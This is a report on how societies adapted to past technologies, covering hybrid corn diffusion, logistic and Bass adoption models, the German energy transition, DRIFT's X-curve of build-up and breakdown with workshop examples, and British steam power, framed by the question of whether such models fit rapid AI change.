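# How societies adapted to past technologies, and whether the X-curve model of societal transitions fits rapid AI change

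## How scholars describe the spread of technology and society's response

People take up a new technology one after another, a process scholars call diffusion. Meanwhile, the firms, skills, laws and habits tied to the old way of doing things adjust, resist or disappear. Rural sociologists and economists worked out the standard account of diffusion in the 1940s and 1950s, mostly by studying American farms. Transition researchers study the wider adjustment. They define a transition as a lasting change in how a society meets a need such as power, transport or heat. Dutch researchers in the field draw it as an X-curve, with one line for the new system being built up and another for the old one breaking down. Nearly all of this scholarship rests on changes that took years or decades. It is unclear whether its findings fit artificial intelligence, whose capability (what a technology can do in a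 test or demonstration) now changes within months.

### Hybrid corn in Iowa

In 1943 Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, two rural sociologists at Iowa State, published the founding study of diffusion. It described how farmers in two small Iowa communities had switched from ordinary corn seed to hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines. Hybrid corn yielded about 20% more per acre, according to Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), and it stood up better to drought and mechanical pickers. But the extra vigour vanished after one generation, so farmers who had always saved seed from their best-looking plants now had to buy it every year.

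Ryan and Gross drew on interviews with 259 farmers in 1941. Gross, then Ryan's research assistant, was assigned to interview farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. All but two of the farmers had adopted hybrid seed between 1928 and 1941. Only 10% had adopted it by 1933 and 40% by 1936, and the pace then slowed as fewer farmers were left to adopt it. Plotted as a running total, these figures form an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off.

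Near-complete adoption of hybrid corn seed took about 13 years. Other counts differ slightly because they start from different points. In a fuller bulletin on the same research, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross report that the seed left the experimental stage about 1927 and reached practically universal use a little over ten years later. In *Adopters of New Farm Ideas*, Bohlen, Coughenour and colleagues give about 14 years. They compare this with soil testing, which most farmers still did not use even though experts had recommended it for more than 20 years.

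Individual farmers adopted hybrid seed more slowly than the steep part of the curve suggests. On average, they adopted it about nine years after first hearing of it. After the first planting, usually a small trial plot, they took another three or four years to decide on hybrids for all their corn land. Most first heard of the seed from a salesman, but a neighbour usually persuaded them to adopt it. Neighbours' influence became central to diffusion theory, though the evidence for it was weaker than its fame suggests. The farmers were recalling decisions up to 13 years old, and, as Rogers points out, Ryan and Gross never asked which other farmers each one had learned from.

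Everett Rogers later sorted adopters into five groups. Adoption dates for farm innovations tend to follow a bell curve, and *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003) describes how Rogers divided that curve at its mean and at standard deviations on either side. The groups are innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). In Iowa, the innovators had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling, and they made more trips to Des Moines.

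These percentages follow from where Rogers divided the groups, though people often misread them as a discovery about human nature. They are the same for an innovation that spreads in two years and one that takes fifty, so a timetable has to be supplied separately. *Economic Benefits from Managing Coffee Berry Borer (Hypothenemus hampei) in Hawaii*, for example, uses the groups to model how coffee growers took up pest control, but the pace, from 16% of infested acres in the first year to 84% three years later, is an added assumption.

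The labels are also slanted. "Laggard" implies that the innovation was good for everyone and that people who held back were at fault. The encyclopedia article *Agricultural Innovation* notes that laggards are often simply in a precarious economic position. By 1983 Rogers had named these problems the pro-innovation bias and the individual-blame bias, and he opened the book with a failed campaign to get Peruvian villagers to boil their drinking water.

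### Putting numbers on the S-curve

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted it to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 American states:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P is the share of acreage under hybrid seed, t is time in years, and K is the ceiling at which the share levels off. The growth rate is b, the constant a shifts the whole curve earlier or later, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The yearly increase is bP(K − P)/K. It depends on both the share already reached and how far that share is below the ceiling, so growth is slow at each end and fastest at half the ceiling.

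The value of b determines how many years P takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, K. Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt. The left side is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, when P is 10% of K, and ln 9, or about 2.2, when P is 90% of K. That is an increase of about 4.4, and the left side increases by b each year, so the rise takes about 4.4/b years.

For Iowa, Griliches estimated b at 1.02, which means adoption took 4.3 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. This matches the recorded spread of hybrids from 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. For Georgia, b was 0.50, which gives 8.8 years, and the ceiling was only 80% of acreage. Georgia also passed the 10% mark later, around 1948, compared with around 1936 for Iowa. "Slower adoption" can therefore mean a later start, a slower rise or a lower ceiling, and these had different causes.

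How fast a technology appears to spread also depends on whether one counts its users or how much they use it. In the two communities that Ryan and Gross studied, 40% of farmers had adopted hybrids by 1936, about the time that hybrids passed 10% of the state's acreage. The two communities may not represent the whole state, but most of these farmers began with a trial plot, so counting users will show adoption years earlier than measuring acreage.

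Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributed the differences in slope to profit. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed everywhere, so they added the most bushels per acre where yields were already high, and the most money per farm where farms grew many acres of corn. Yield and corn acreage per farm accounted for a large part of the differences between areas, while sociologists' variables such as the level of living did not help to explain differences between states. Griliches conceded that the economic and sociological explanations are hard to separate, since "poor people and poor corn are very closely correlated in the United States."

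*Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* later challenged the profit explanation, arguing that hybrid corn had no unambiguous economic advantage in 1936. It attributes early adoption more to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture than to profit, and later adoption to drought. Henry Wallace, who led the department, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still held a financial interest in it. If this account is right, the logistic curve still fits Iowa's acreage just as well, because a good fit shows that adoption sped up and then slowed down, but not whether profit, the campaign or drought caused it.

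Griliches called the curve a summary device, "perhaps somewhat more sophisticated than a simple average." Working in hindsight, he found each state's ceiling by trying values on graph paper until the points lay on a straight line. This method works only once adoption has begun to level off. When only the first few per cent have adopted, a curve that will level off at 20% looks almost the same as one that will reach 100%. This is the main reason to distrust forecasts made from the early part of an S-curve.

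The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a related model in 1969 that separates two sources of adoption:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing. The left side is the chance that somebody who has not yet adopted does so at time t. Bass made this chance the sum of a constant p, for outside influences such as advertising, and a term qF(t) that grows with the number of people who already have the product. Multiplying f(t) by m, the number of eventual adopters, gives sales to new buyers. If p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic, with q in place of b.

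In Iowa, p covers the salesmen's influence and q covers the neighbours'. In 1990, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann pooled many applications of such models and found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, new adoptions peak a little after the sixth year, and adoption takes about nine and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%.

### From invention to reorganisation

Diffusion curves start late in a technology's life. The geneticist G. H. Shull proposed crossing inbred lines of corn in 1908, but the seed was too expensive to produce. Donald Jones solved that problem in 1918 with the double cross, a cross between two crosses. Product development took most of the next 15 years. Henry Wallace founded the first company devoted entirely to hybrid seed corn in 1926, but it did not distribute a hybrid that lasted more than a few years until 1931. Hybrids from the Iowa and Indiana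 experiment stations reached farmers in commercial quantities in 1933. Iowa's farmers appear to have adopted hybrid corn quickly if adoption is measured from when they could buy good seed rather than from 1908.

The delay was longer in the South because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing region. Griliches called hybrid corn an invention of "a method of innovating", and warned against blaming southern farmers for ignoring seed that was not available to them until the mid-1940s. His figures also provide a rare measurement of the gap between capability and use. He compared the first year in which hybrids clearly outyielded ordinary corn in each area's field tests with the year in which adoption reached 10% of the area's ceiling, and found an average lag of about two years.

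Adoption figures reveal little about how an industry reorganises after it takes up a new technology. In the 1960s, California's tomato growers adopted a mechanical harvester, along with a hard tomato bred to withstand it. The machine took over the industry within about six years, a success if measured by adoption alone. Over roughly the same period, *Agricultural Innovation* reports, the number of tomato farmers in the state fell from 4,000 to 600, and 18,000 workers who rode the machines and sorted the fruit replaced some 32,000 hand pickers. Production also moved to districts whose soil and weather suited the new tomato, so many of the growers who had feared a labour shortage did not benefit from the harvester.

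Users also don't always decide alone whether to adopt a technology. Until 1968 American car owners chose whether to pay for seat belts. A federal law then required belts in every new car, though wearing them stayed voluntary. For the 1974 models, another federal law required an interlock that kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front had buckled up. Drivers hated it so much that Congress reversed the rule. Rogers concludes from cases like this that adoption is usually fastest when an authority makes the decision, but that people often find ways around it afterwards.

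Reorganisation matters most for what economists call a general-purpose technology. The standard definition, given by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995, is a technology that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving for a long time, and that prompts further inventions in the industries using it. Electricity fits this definition, but hybrid corn does not, because it changed only one crop, despite its effect on farming. The definition implies that progress can be slow, because each industry has to invent its own machines and methods to get much out of the technology. Industries have little reason to do this while the technology is still poor, and its makers have less reason to improve it while few industries use it, so each side can wait years for the other.

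### Why old systems hold on

Transition researchers explain the delay by looking at the old system. Their main framework, the multi-level perspective, has three levels. The regime is the dominant arrangement of technologies, rules, firms, skills and habits in a field. A niche is a small protected setting, such as a subsidised market or a research programme, where people can develop an alternative that would fail in open competition. The landscape is the set of wider conditions that put pressure on the regime from outside, either suddenly, like wars and recessions, or gradually, like demographic change.

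A regime can outlast a better alternative through several mechanisms, which Wesche and Hendriks (2026) list in *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions*. Owners have already paid for their plants and pipelines, and decades of practice and large-scale production have made the old technology cheap and reliable. Engineers and managers look for improvements where they have always found them. Suppliers, regulators and customers know each other, and households have arranged their lives around the existing product. Regulations written for incumbents favour them, and incumbents lobby to keep those rules. A newcomer therefore has to compete with the existing product and with the investments, routines and laws built around it.

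A regime opens to change when a niche alternative improves while the regime is in trouble. The alternative gets cheaper, other inventions supply what it lacked, and powerful groups back it. Meanwhile, a shock or slow pressure from the landscape weakens confidence in the old arrangement. Wesche and Hendriks divide a transition into four phases: experiments in niches, a foothold in small markets where one design becomes standard, open competition in the main market, and a final phase in which the new system becomes part of rules, professions and habits and has its own lock-in mechanisms.

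Their example is German electricity. In the 1980s wind and solar power were costly and performed badly, and research programmes sustained their development. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned many Germans against nuclear power and led some farmers and activists to put up wind turbines. In 1990 parliament passed a law requiring utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90% of the retail price. It passed almost by accident, because the government was preoccupied with reunification, and few expected much of it. Angela Merkel, then environment minister, thought in 1994 that renewables would probably never exceed 4% of supply.

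A government of Social Democrats and Greens took office in Germany in 1998 and guaranteed premium payments for renewable electricity for 20 years. Households, farmers and municipal companies built most of the new renewable capacity, while the four big utilities invested in coal and gas plants. The utilities won longer operating lives for their nuclear plants after the 2009 election but lost them after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Their incomes fell, and in 2014 one of them, E.ON, split into one company for renewables and grids and another for conventional power stations.

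Renewables rose from 3.6% of German electricity in 1990 to 44.6% in 2022. Fitting a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to those two points gives a growth rate of about 0.096 a year. At that rate, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 46 years, more than ten times as long as hybrid corn took in Iowa. The estimate is rough because it relies on two points and an assumed ceiling, but it is consistent with the range of around 25 to 50 years that DRIFT, the Dutch research institute behind much of the work on the X-curve, gives for a transition. Economists who measure adoption lags across countries have also found lags of decades for many older technologies.

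Lock-in accounts for much of that length. Power stations and pipelines last for decades, and few owners scrap them early unless they are forced to or face heavy losses. A new system also needs things that cannot all be built at once, which in the German case were grids, storage, meters, market rules and trained installers. The corn farmer needed only different seed and could keep the same land and buyers. The length also partly reflects how DRIFT defines a transition, as a fundamental change in culture, structures and practices. A quick substitution inside an existing regime does not qualify. The range of 25 to 50 years therefore describes the cases that researchers have chosen to call transitions, and does not establish how fast such a change could happen.

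The framework has weaknesses that matter for any new application. Critics of its early versions said it was unclear what counted as a regime in a given case. Scholars responded by separating the tangible system of plants, products and users from the regime, meaning its rules and institutions, though many people still use the word for both. Ecologists use "regime shift" for a different kind of change, such as a reef's change from coral to algae. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* that loose borrowing between fields has spread the idea that transitions are typically abrupt and irreversible. The German transition was gradual and could have been reversed. The framework also explains much of that case only in hindsight. Chernobyl and Fukushima now make sense as landscape shocks, but an observer in 1994 could not have used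 the three levels to tell that Merkel was wrong.

### Cultural lag and Collingridge's dilemma

Worry about slow institutions is older than these models. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn called the problem cultural lag. Ogburn argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. Tools, machines and buildings usually change first, and the laws, customs and beliefs that people use to manage them follow later. The period of maladjustment in between can be long.

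Ogburn's best-known case is industrial accidents. Under the old common law, an injured worker generally had to prove that the employer was at fault. That rule was reasonable enough for a small workshop, but in factories with fast machinery it left many injured workers and their families with nothing. American states began passing lasting workers' compensation laws only around 1910, after decades of factory injuries.

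The objection to cultural lag is that it takes the technology as given and assumes society must catch up. People who disagree about what counts as a good adjustment will also disagree about whether there is a lag, and sometimes the law changes first, as it did with the German purchase obligation. Ogburn later acknowledged that either part of a culture might change first. Institutional lag is a narrower measure that avoids some of these problems. It is the time from a technology's first commercial use to the first enforced general rule on it, so it can be measured without judging whether the rule was wise.

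David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a different reason for slow response in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to control because little money and few habits depend on it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and daily routines depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge used the motor car as an example. In the 1900s, a British royal commission considered dust from untarred roads one of the car's most serious problems.

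Ogburn considered the delay mostly a failing and thought better social science and quicker lawmaking could shorten it. Collingridge's example suggests that a quicker parliament would have regulated dust and missed the larger problems. He doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and argued for decisions that are easy to correct. He advised watching for signs of error, keeping alternatives available, and being wary of projects whose long lead times and heavy investment make mistakes hard to undo.

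## The X-curve and how it is used

Collingridge worried that a technology becomes hard to remove once people depend on it. By the early 2010s, several governments faced that problem. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, German politicians planned to close the country's nuclear plants. In the Netherlands, earthquakes in 2012 started a debate about ending gas extraction in Groningen. Officials wanted to know how to take apart a large system that people still relied on, but transition researchers had mostly studied how new systems get started.

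### From an S to an X

The X-curve came from DRIFT, which opened in Rotterdam in 2004 as part of a national research programme. DRIFT does consultancy and teaching as well as research, and its clients often include policymakers who belong to the regime under discussion. In *An actionable understanding of societal transitions*, Hebinck, Diercks and colleagues (2022) argue that the field's two main models had become a poor guide for these policymakers. The multi-level perspective follows an alternative as it leaves its niche and competes with the regime. The multi-phase model, which owes much to Rogers, applies an S-curve to a whole transition, from predevelopment through take-off and acceleration to stabilisation. Both models are mainly about the newcomer. Hebinck and colleagues add that people have the same bias, citing research in which people trying to solve a problem systematically overlooked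 that they could take something away.

The complaint is a little overstated, because some transition scholars were already writing about the decline of old industries by 2012, and the X-curve draws on their work. Ecologists also had a model of collapse and renewal, the panarchy cycle, but it offered little advice on what people could do, and officials needed something they could use in a meeting.

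Derk Loorbach of DRIFT had most of the elements of the X-curve by June 2014. Loorbach's slides for a talk in Berlin, *Transition management* (2014), pair "build-up" with "break-down" and list ways to phase out a system, including compensation funds. The first X-curve appeared that October in *To Transition! Governance Panarchy in the New Transformation* (2014), Loorbach's inaugural address at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Loorbach labelled three quadrants of the drawing "bottom-up", "top-down" and "phase out", but left the upper right quadrant, where the new system ends up, unlabelled.

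*Panarchy, for a transition with less disruption*, Bio Based Press' account of the lecture, helps to explain the labels. Loorbach thought that citizens' initiatives often lacked continuity and impact, and that they tended to gain a foothold where people with official posts, notably civil servants, also took part. A transition would therefore need both pressure from below and decisions from above, with the balance changing over time.

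The drawing shifted policy discussions towards phase-out, but users soon wanted to know what happens along each line. The present version, which names five dynamics on each line, builds on a review of the field, Loorbach, Frantzeskaki and Avelino's *Sustainability Transitions Research* (2017). Around the same time, DRIFT tried the more detailed curve in a project for the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and the Environment, which wanted to know how far transitions had come in energy, mobility, the circular economy (the reuse of materials), cities and climate adaptation. The project produced short descriptions of all ten dynamics, which DRIFT later gave to workshop participants. Hebinck and colleagues say the project tested the framework, but they found only that it helped researchers and officials hold a useful conversation, not whether the ten dynamics occur, or occur in that order.

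The labels have mixed origins. The idea that creation and destruction go together comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who called it creative destruction. "Chaos" is borrowed from complexity theory and from the ecologists' cycle of collapse and renewal. Krueger and colleagues warn about this kind of borrowing.

### The five dynamics of breakdown

The falling line starts at the upper left, with a regime that almost everyone supports. The people who run it focus on optimisation, improving what exists without questioning it. Wesche and Hendriks (2026), in *Explorative Transition Governance*, give the example of plastic packaging, where the industry responds to growing concern about waste with lighter and more recyclable plastics. These may be real improvements, but every investment in them makes a more fundamental change harder. Loorbach (2015), in *Towards a new transformation and new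 governance*, argues that governments also depend in practice on keeping unsustainable regimes going.

Wesche and Hendriks take the packaging example no further than this early stage, so the rest of the story has to be imagined.

Destabilisation begins when outside pressure continues and improvements no longer relieve it. Incidents create a sense of urgency, and people start to argue about the direction of the whole system. For example, if doctors linked plastic particles to a common illness and cities refused to keep paying for the waste, supermarkets that used to ask for thinner plastic might start to question whether they should use plastic at all.

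Chaos is a sudden loss of security. Established organisations fail, governments intervene drastically, opposing interests come into open conflict, and nobody knows what will replace the old arrangement. In the packaging story, a court might suspend the sale of one common plastic. Food companies would then have to order new machinery without knowing whether glass, paper or reusable crates would become the standard.

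Breakdown follows when the regime can no longer function. People let go of the established order, and it becomes clear who is losing. Plastics factories close, and some towns lose their largest employer.

Phase-out is the deliberate, stepwise removal of what remains of the old system. The ministry project's description includes "saying goodbye" and dealing with loss. For plastic packaging, parliament might set an end date for each type, exempt medical products and pay for retraining. Phase-out's position at the end of the line is odd, though, because a government can announce a phase-out while the old system is still thriving, and the announcement may be what destabilises it.

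### The five dynamics of build-up

The rising line starts at the lower left with experimentation, which means trying out radical new ideas in niches. In packaging, these ideas are bio-based materials and reusable containers. Wesche and Hendriks say that such alternatives are still too immature to challenge plastic, and that the industry has no shared sense of urgency to change.

Acceleration begins as alternatives become cheaper, more visible and better understood, and as the people behind them start working together. For example, the people running several small schemes for reusable containers might agree on one design, so that a customer can return a jar to any shop. More people then use the schemes, and more of them doubt that throwaway plastic has a future.

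In the next dynamic, emergence, the alternative develops its own structures. Transition researchers call this a niche-regime, an organised alternative that is no longer marginal but not yet dominant. It might consist of washing depots, delivery routes and companies that earn their income from them. By then, most people accept that a transition is necessary.

Institutionalisation starts when people from the old regime join in, forming alliances with the newcomers and combining elements of both systems into new routines and norms. A plastics manufacturer might start making durable crates, and regulators might write hygiene rules for washed jars. In the last stage, stabilisation, reusable packaging is normal and its managers spend their time adjusting and optimising it, which is also how the falling line began.

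The lines affect each other. Optimisation can hold back experiments, since every cut in the cost of plastic makes it harder for reusable jars to compete. A successful experiment can also destabilise the regime by showing that there is another way to do the job. Chaos gives alternatives room to grow, but a fast-growing alternative can also cause the chaos. Wesche and Hendriks call this period without a dominant regime a "transition space". Later, phase-out makes room for new institutions and habits.

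One event can also belong on both lines. The inventor of a more recyclable plastic sees it as an experiment, while somebody who wants to get rid of throwaway packaging sees it as optimisation. Hebinck and colleagues accept this. They consider the notion of a transition subjective, and think people should debate what counts as the regime and what counts as an alternative.

### Transition management

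The X-curve belongs to a wider practice called transition management, which DRIFT's researchers describe as "long-term planning through small steps". Although the name suggests that transitions can be managed, Loorbach says in the Berlin slides that they are not manageable or predictable, but that people can anticipate, influence, guide and accelerate them.

The work takes place in a transition arena, a small network of people the organisers select because they are ahead of their field. These frontrunners first agree on what the problem is and what future they want. They then work backwards from that future to the steps that would lead to it (backcasting). Next they look for coalitions and targets that could change existing structures, and run experiments. Throughout, they monitor what happens and revise their plans. Wesche and Hendriks call these activities strategic, tactical, operational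 and reflexive. The activities form a cycle, and the starting point depends on how far the transition has come.

Ghent, in Belgium, had a climate arena of this kind. Loorbach's slides list working groups on urban farming, the art sector and energy efficiency in business among its results, along with "inspiration to political parties". The list shows activity, but not how much of it would have happened without the arena. Wesche and Hendriks concede that it is extremely difficult to evaluate how far any intervention contributes to a long-term transition. Another problem is that selecting frontrunners helps the group think beyond present policy but leaves out many of the people who would bear the losses on the falling line.

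### Three documented uses

Hebinck and colleagues report on three projects in which groups filled in the X-curve with sticky notes or on a digital board.

The simplest example was a university exercise on the global food system. After a one-hour lecture, 45 bachelor students worked in groups of five. They described a sustainable food system, then listed what should disappear, what should grow, and what should stay in a modified form. They wanted to remove single-use plastic packaging, monocultures and the year-round supply of produce from all over the world. Their candidates for growth included rooftop farms, floating farms and food banks. The facilitators concluded that showing growth and decline in one picture helped the students see the system as a whole.

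Hebinck (2021) reports, in the supplement to *An actionable understanding of societal transitions*, that students on the same course also applied the curve to start-ups and social enterprises, and had trouble connecting a single enterprise to changes in its whole sector. They saw chaos as something bad to avoid, and asked whether a transition could happen without it. Hebinck treats this mainly as a misunderstanding to clear up with better teaching, but I think the question was a good one. Hybrid corn suggests that a rapid change of technology, at least, can happen without chaos.

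The second project was advisory work for the ministry, by then called the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water. Civil servants from three directorates first set the boundaries of each system, such as whether mobility included aviation, and described the future they wanted. For mobility, they went beyond replacing petrol engines with electric ones and questioned the dominance of the private car. Groups of five to ten then placed examples of the ten dynamics on a large print of the curve. In a second round, they used another colour to mark where the ministry could intervene. DRIFT combined the results with interviews and desk research. A shortened version of its findings on mobility follows.

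| Dynamic | Examples in Dutch mobility, from Hebinck and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | Biofuel mixed into fossil fuel; heavy spending on roads; rising car ownership and air travel |
| Destabilisation | Congestion, crowded trains, "flight shame", EU climate policy |
| Chaos | Sudden cut in the speed limit from 130 to 100 km/h; court ruling on nitrogen emissions |
| Breakdown | Lower parking norms in residential areas |
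| Phase-out | Plans to ban sales of new fossil-fuel cars, and for an emission-free centre in Amsterdam, both in 2030 |
| Experimentation | Self-driving vehicles, hydrogen and other new fuels, mobility cooperatives |
| Acceleration | Shared bicycles, e-scooters and cars |
| Emergence | Electric cars, e-bikes, city centres designed around bicycles |
| Institutionalisation | Modest signs, mostly in policy plans |
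| Stabilisation | None identified |

The exercise found examples of nine of the ten dynamics at the same time. Car ownership was still rising while the government's plan to ban new fossil-fuel cars already counted as phase-out. The exercise also classified a lower speed limit as chaos, although that is a mild event. The result is a useful inventory of developments in Dutch mobility, but it is hard to tell from it how far the transition had progressed.

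The civil servants do seem to have learned about their own habits. According to Hebinck, the ministry had a persistent bias towards innovation, and using the X-curve made breakdown and phase-out a core topic of discussion. In the sessions on the circular economy, participants saw that better technology for turning waste into energy could prolong a system that depends on waste. They also began to ask whether the ministry had the skills and powers to steer the changes they wanted.

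The third project, Healthy Pregnancy 4 All-3, ran from 2018 to 2021 in six Dutch municipalities where many babies were born too early or too small. Researchers interviewed eight to ten professionals in each municipality and then held two group sessions there, 12 in all, with 96 participants. Midwives, general practitioners, social workers and local officials discussed what to build up, what to break down and what to continue. They voted with stickers on which actions to take within one year, within five years and later. Each municipality's X-curve became the basis of a local action agenda.

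Some participants found the curve too abstract. Medical staff preferred practical solutions, and many people talked about individual patients and clients rather than the system. Participants also found it much easier to propose new activities than to name existing ones that should stop, even though many complained that they were too busy and tired of constant new projects. This fits the claim that people overlook subtraction, and is probably the best argument for drawing the falling line.

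Hebinck and colleagues call their paper a practice note and say that they do not test the framework's effectiveness or present evidence of concrete impacts. They selected three of DRIFT's own projects for their variety and reviewed them afterwards, relying on their own experience and on session reports. No comparable group did the same planning without the curve. The projects show that students, officials and midwives can use the diagram with help, and that it prompts them to discuss decline. It is unknown whether they then made better decisions, or whether more babies were born healthy as a result.

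### What the diagram leaves out

The X-curve has acknowledged gaps. The drawing has no time scale, so it would look the same whether the change took five years or a hundred. It also leaves out outside trends, which the multi-level perspective calls the landscape, so the students had to write developments such as digitalisation and the COVID-19 pandemic in the margin.

The boundaries between neighbouring dynamics are also unclear. Hebinck and colleagues give no criterion for when acceleration becomes emergence, and workshop participants disagreed about where to put things. Finally, the two lines in the drawing appear to keep pace with each other, so that breakdown happens just as the new system becomes institutionalised. Hebinck and colleagues say the lines can be out of step, which would produce quite different figures.

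These gaps matter more when the X-curve is used to study history than when it is used in a workshop. If observers can choose what counts as the regime, decide which stage an event belongs to, and let the lines run at different speeds, almost any course of events would fit the model, so finding that a past change fits is weak evidence that the model is right.

Some later users have filled the gaps with other tools. Matti, Bontoux and Jensen's *Strategic foresight framework for addressing agency in sustainability transitions* describes how European Commission researchers used the curve while preparing the Commission's 2023 Strategic Foresight Report. They wrote four scenarios for a sustainable EU in 2050 and worked backwards from each, placing changes at time steps between 2050 and the present. They also renamed build-up "scale-up" because they thought participants would find it easier to understand.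 In one scenario, governments use regulation and taxes to push out harmful farming, and in another, market forces do it. The curve could represent both, but the dates and causes came from the scenarios. This use was not entirely independent of DRIFT, because Matti had co-written its guide to the method, Silvestri, Diercks and Matti's *X-curve toolkit* (2022).

Wesche and Hendriks caution that many of the changes transition researchers hope for, in energy, mobility, food and health care, appear to be stuck in the early dynamics. Electricity and the fossil-fuel car are among the few examples that have gone further. They add that the curve's description of the later stages is therefore much more speculative and relies on historical cases such as the modernisation of Dutch agriculture.

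The other caution is that the rising line only means that something is becoming dominant. A society could go through the same sequence and end up with a regime that is less sustainable or less just than the one it replaced. Workshop participants can easily miss this because they usually begin by describing a future they want, which makes the rising line look like progress.

### Five dates for comparing cases

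The X-curve has no time scale, so it cannot show whether one transition was faster than another. This report therefore adds five dates to each of the following cases. DRIFT's researchers do not use these dates.

1. First commercial use is the year in which somebody first sold the technology, or used it in a business, outside a trial.
2. Adoption by half of likely users is the year in which half of the people, households or firms with a practical use for the technology had taken it up. Where historians have only a share of output or of installed power, that share has to stand in for users.
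3. The first general rule is the earliest law or regulation on the technology that covered a whole class of makers or users across a country or state. A permit for one company does not count.
4. The first enforced rule is the earliest general rule that officials actually made people obey, for example through inspections, fines or court cases. The institutional lag ends at this date.
5. The old system's fall to a tenth of its peak is the year in which its use dropped to 10% of the highest level it had reached, in whatever unit suits the case, such as horses, workers or tonnes of coal.

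Hybrid corn illustrates these dates. The first is 1926, if the founding of Henry Wallace's company counts as first commercial use. Soon after 1936, more than half of the farmers Ryan and Gross studied had adopted hybrid seed, and by 1940 ordinary seed was down to a tenth of Iowa's corn acreage. The old seed almost disappeared within about four years of the halfway point, though the halfway point is based on farmers and the 1940 figure on acreage. The corn studies give no dates for rules.

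The dates cover adoption, rules and decline, but not the experiments, conflict and chaos that the X-curve also describes. They don't show who lost a livelihood. Some old systems never fall to a tenth of their peak, and if a change is still under way, several of the dates may be in the future.

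## Steam power and mechanised textiles in Britain, 1760s to 1870s

Between the 1760s and the 1870s, British textile production moved from cottages to mills, and steam engines overtook water wheels as industry's main source of power. The two changes happened at different times. Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771, and many mills kept using water power for decades. Laws on factories, unions and towns came later still, and the earliest had little effect because Parliament paid nobody to enforce them.

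### Why steam spread slowly

Steam engines pumped water out of mines long before James Watt improved them. Thomas Newcomen's engine, in use from about 1712, cooled the steam inside the cylinder to create a partial vacuum, and air pressure then pushed the piston down. Reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted a lot of coal. Watt patented a design in 1769 that condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. In the 1780s Watt and others also found ways to make engines turn a shaft smoothly enough to drive machinery.

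Newcomen's engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives these figures and attributes the later gains to higher steam pressure, which cut coal use to 5 pounds by the mid-19th century and 2 pounds by the early 20th. Before these gains, steam was most economical where coal was cheap. Cornwall's tin mines, where coal was very expensive, pioneered high-pressure engines early in the 19th century. Northern textile mills had cheaper coal and less reason to change, and high pressure did not pay for them until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s.

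Steam also had to compete with the water wheel, which needed no fuel and for many users remained cheaper for a very long time. The table combines Crafts's figures for installed power with the yearly cost of one steam horsepower, mostly for a textile mill near a coalfield.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 (mine pumping) |
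| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

Steam power took about 60 years after Watt's patent to match water power, which itself more than doubled between 1760 and 1830. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services hardly used any.

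Crafts used growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources, to estimate how much steam added to growth in output per worker. One part of steam's contribution is the growth of steam capital per worker multiplied by that capital's share of national income. The other is the saving to the economy as steam power became cheaper. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but steam engines earned only about 0.4% of national income, so the first part added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth.

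Including railways, steam's contribution was 0.01 percentage points a year before 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, and 0.20 from 1830 to 1850. It peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, when railways accounted for about two-thirds of it, and then fell to 0.21. The peak came at least 80 years after Watt's patent. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the delay at about a hundred years.

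These estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as the advantages firms gained by clustering in steam-powered cities. Crafts argues that these benefits were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Including these benefits would probably raise the late peak.

### Engels' pause

Slow productivity growth left little extra income to share, and workers may not have received their part of it. Friedrich Engels made that charge in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). In *Engels’ pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named the period after Engels and compared the growth of output and wages. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12% and did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. Over the 60 years after 1840, output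 per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

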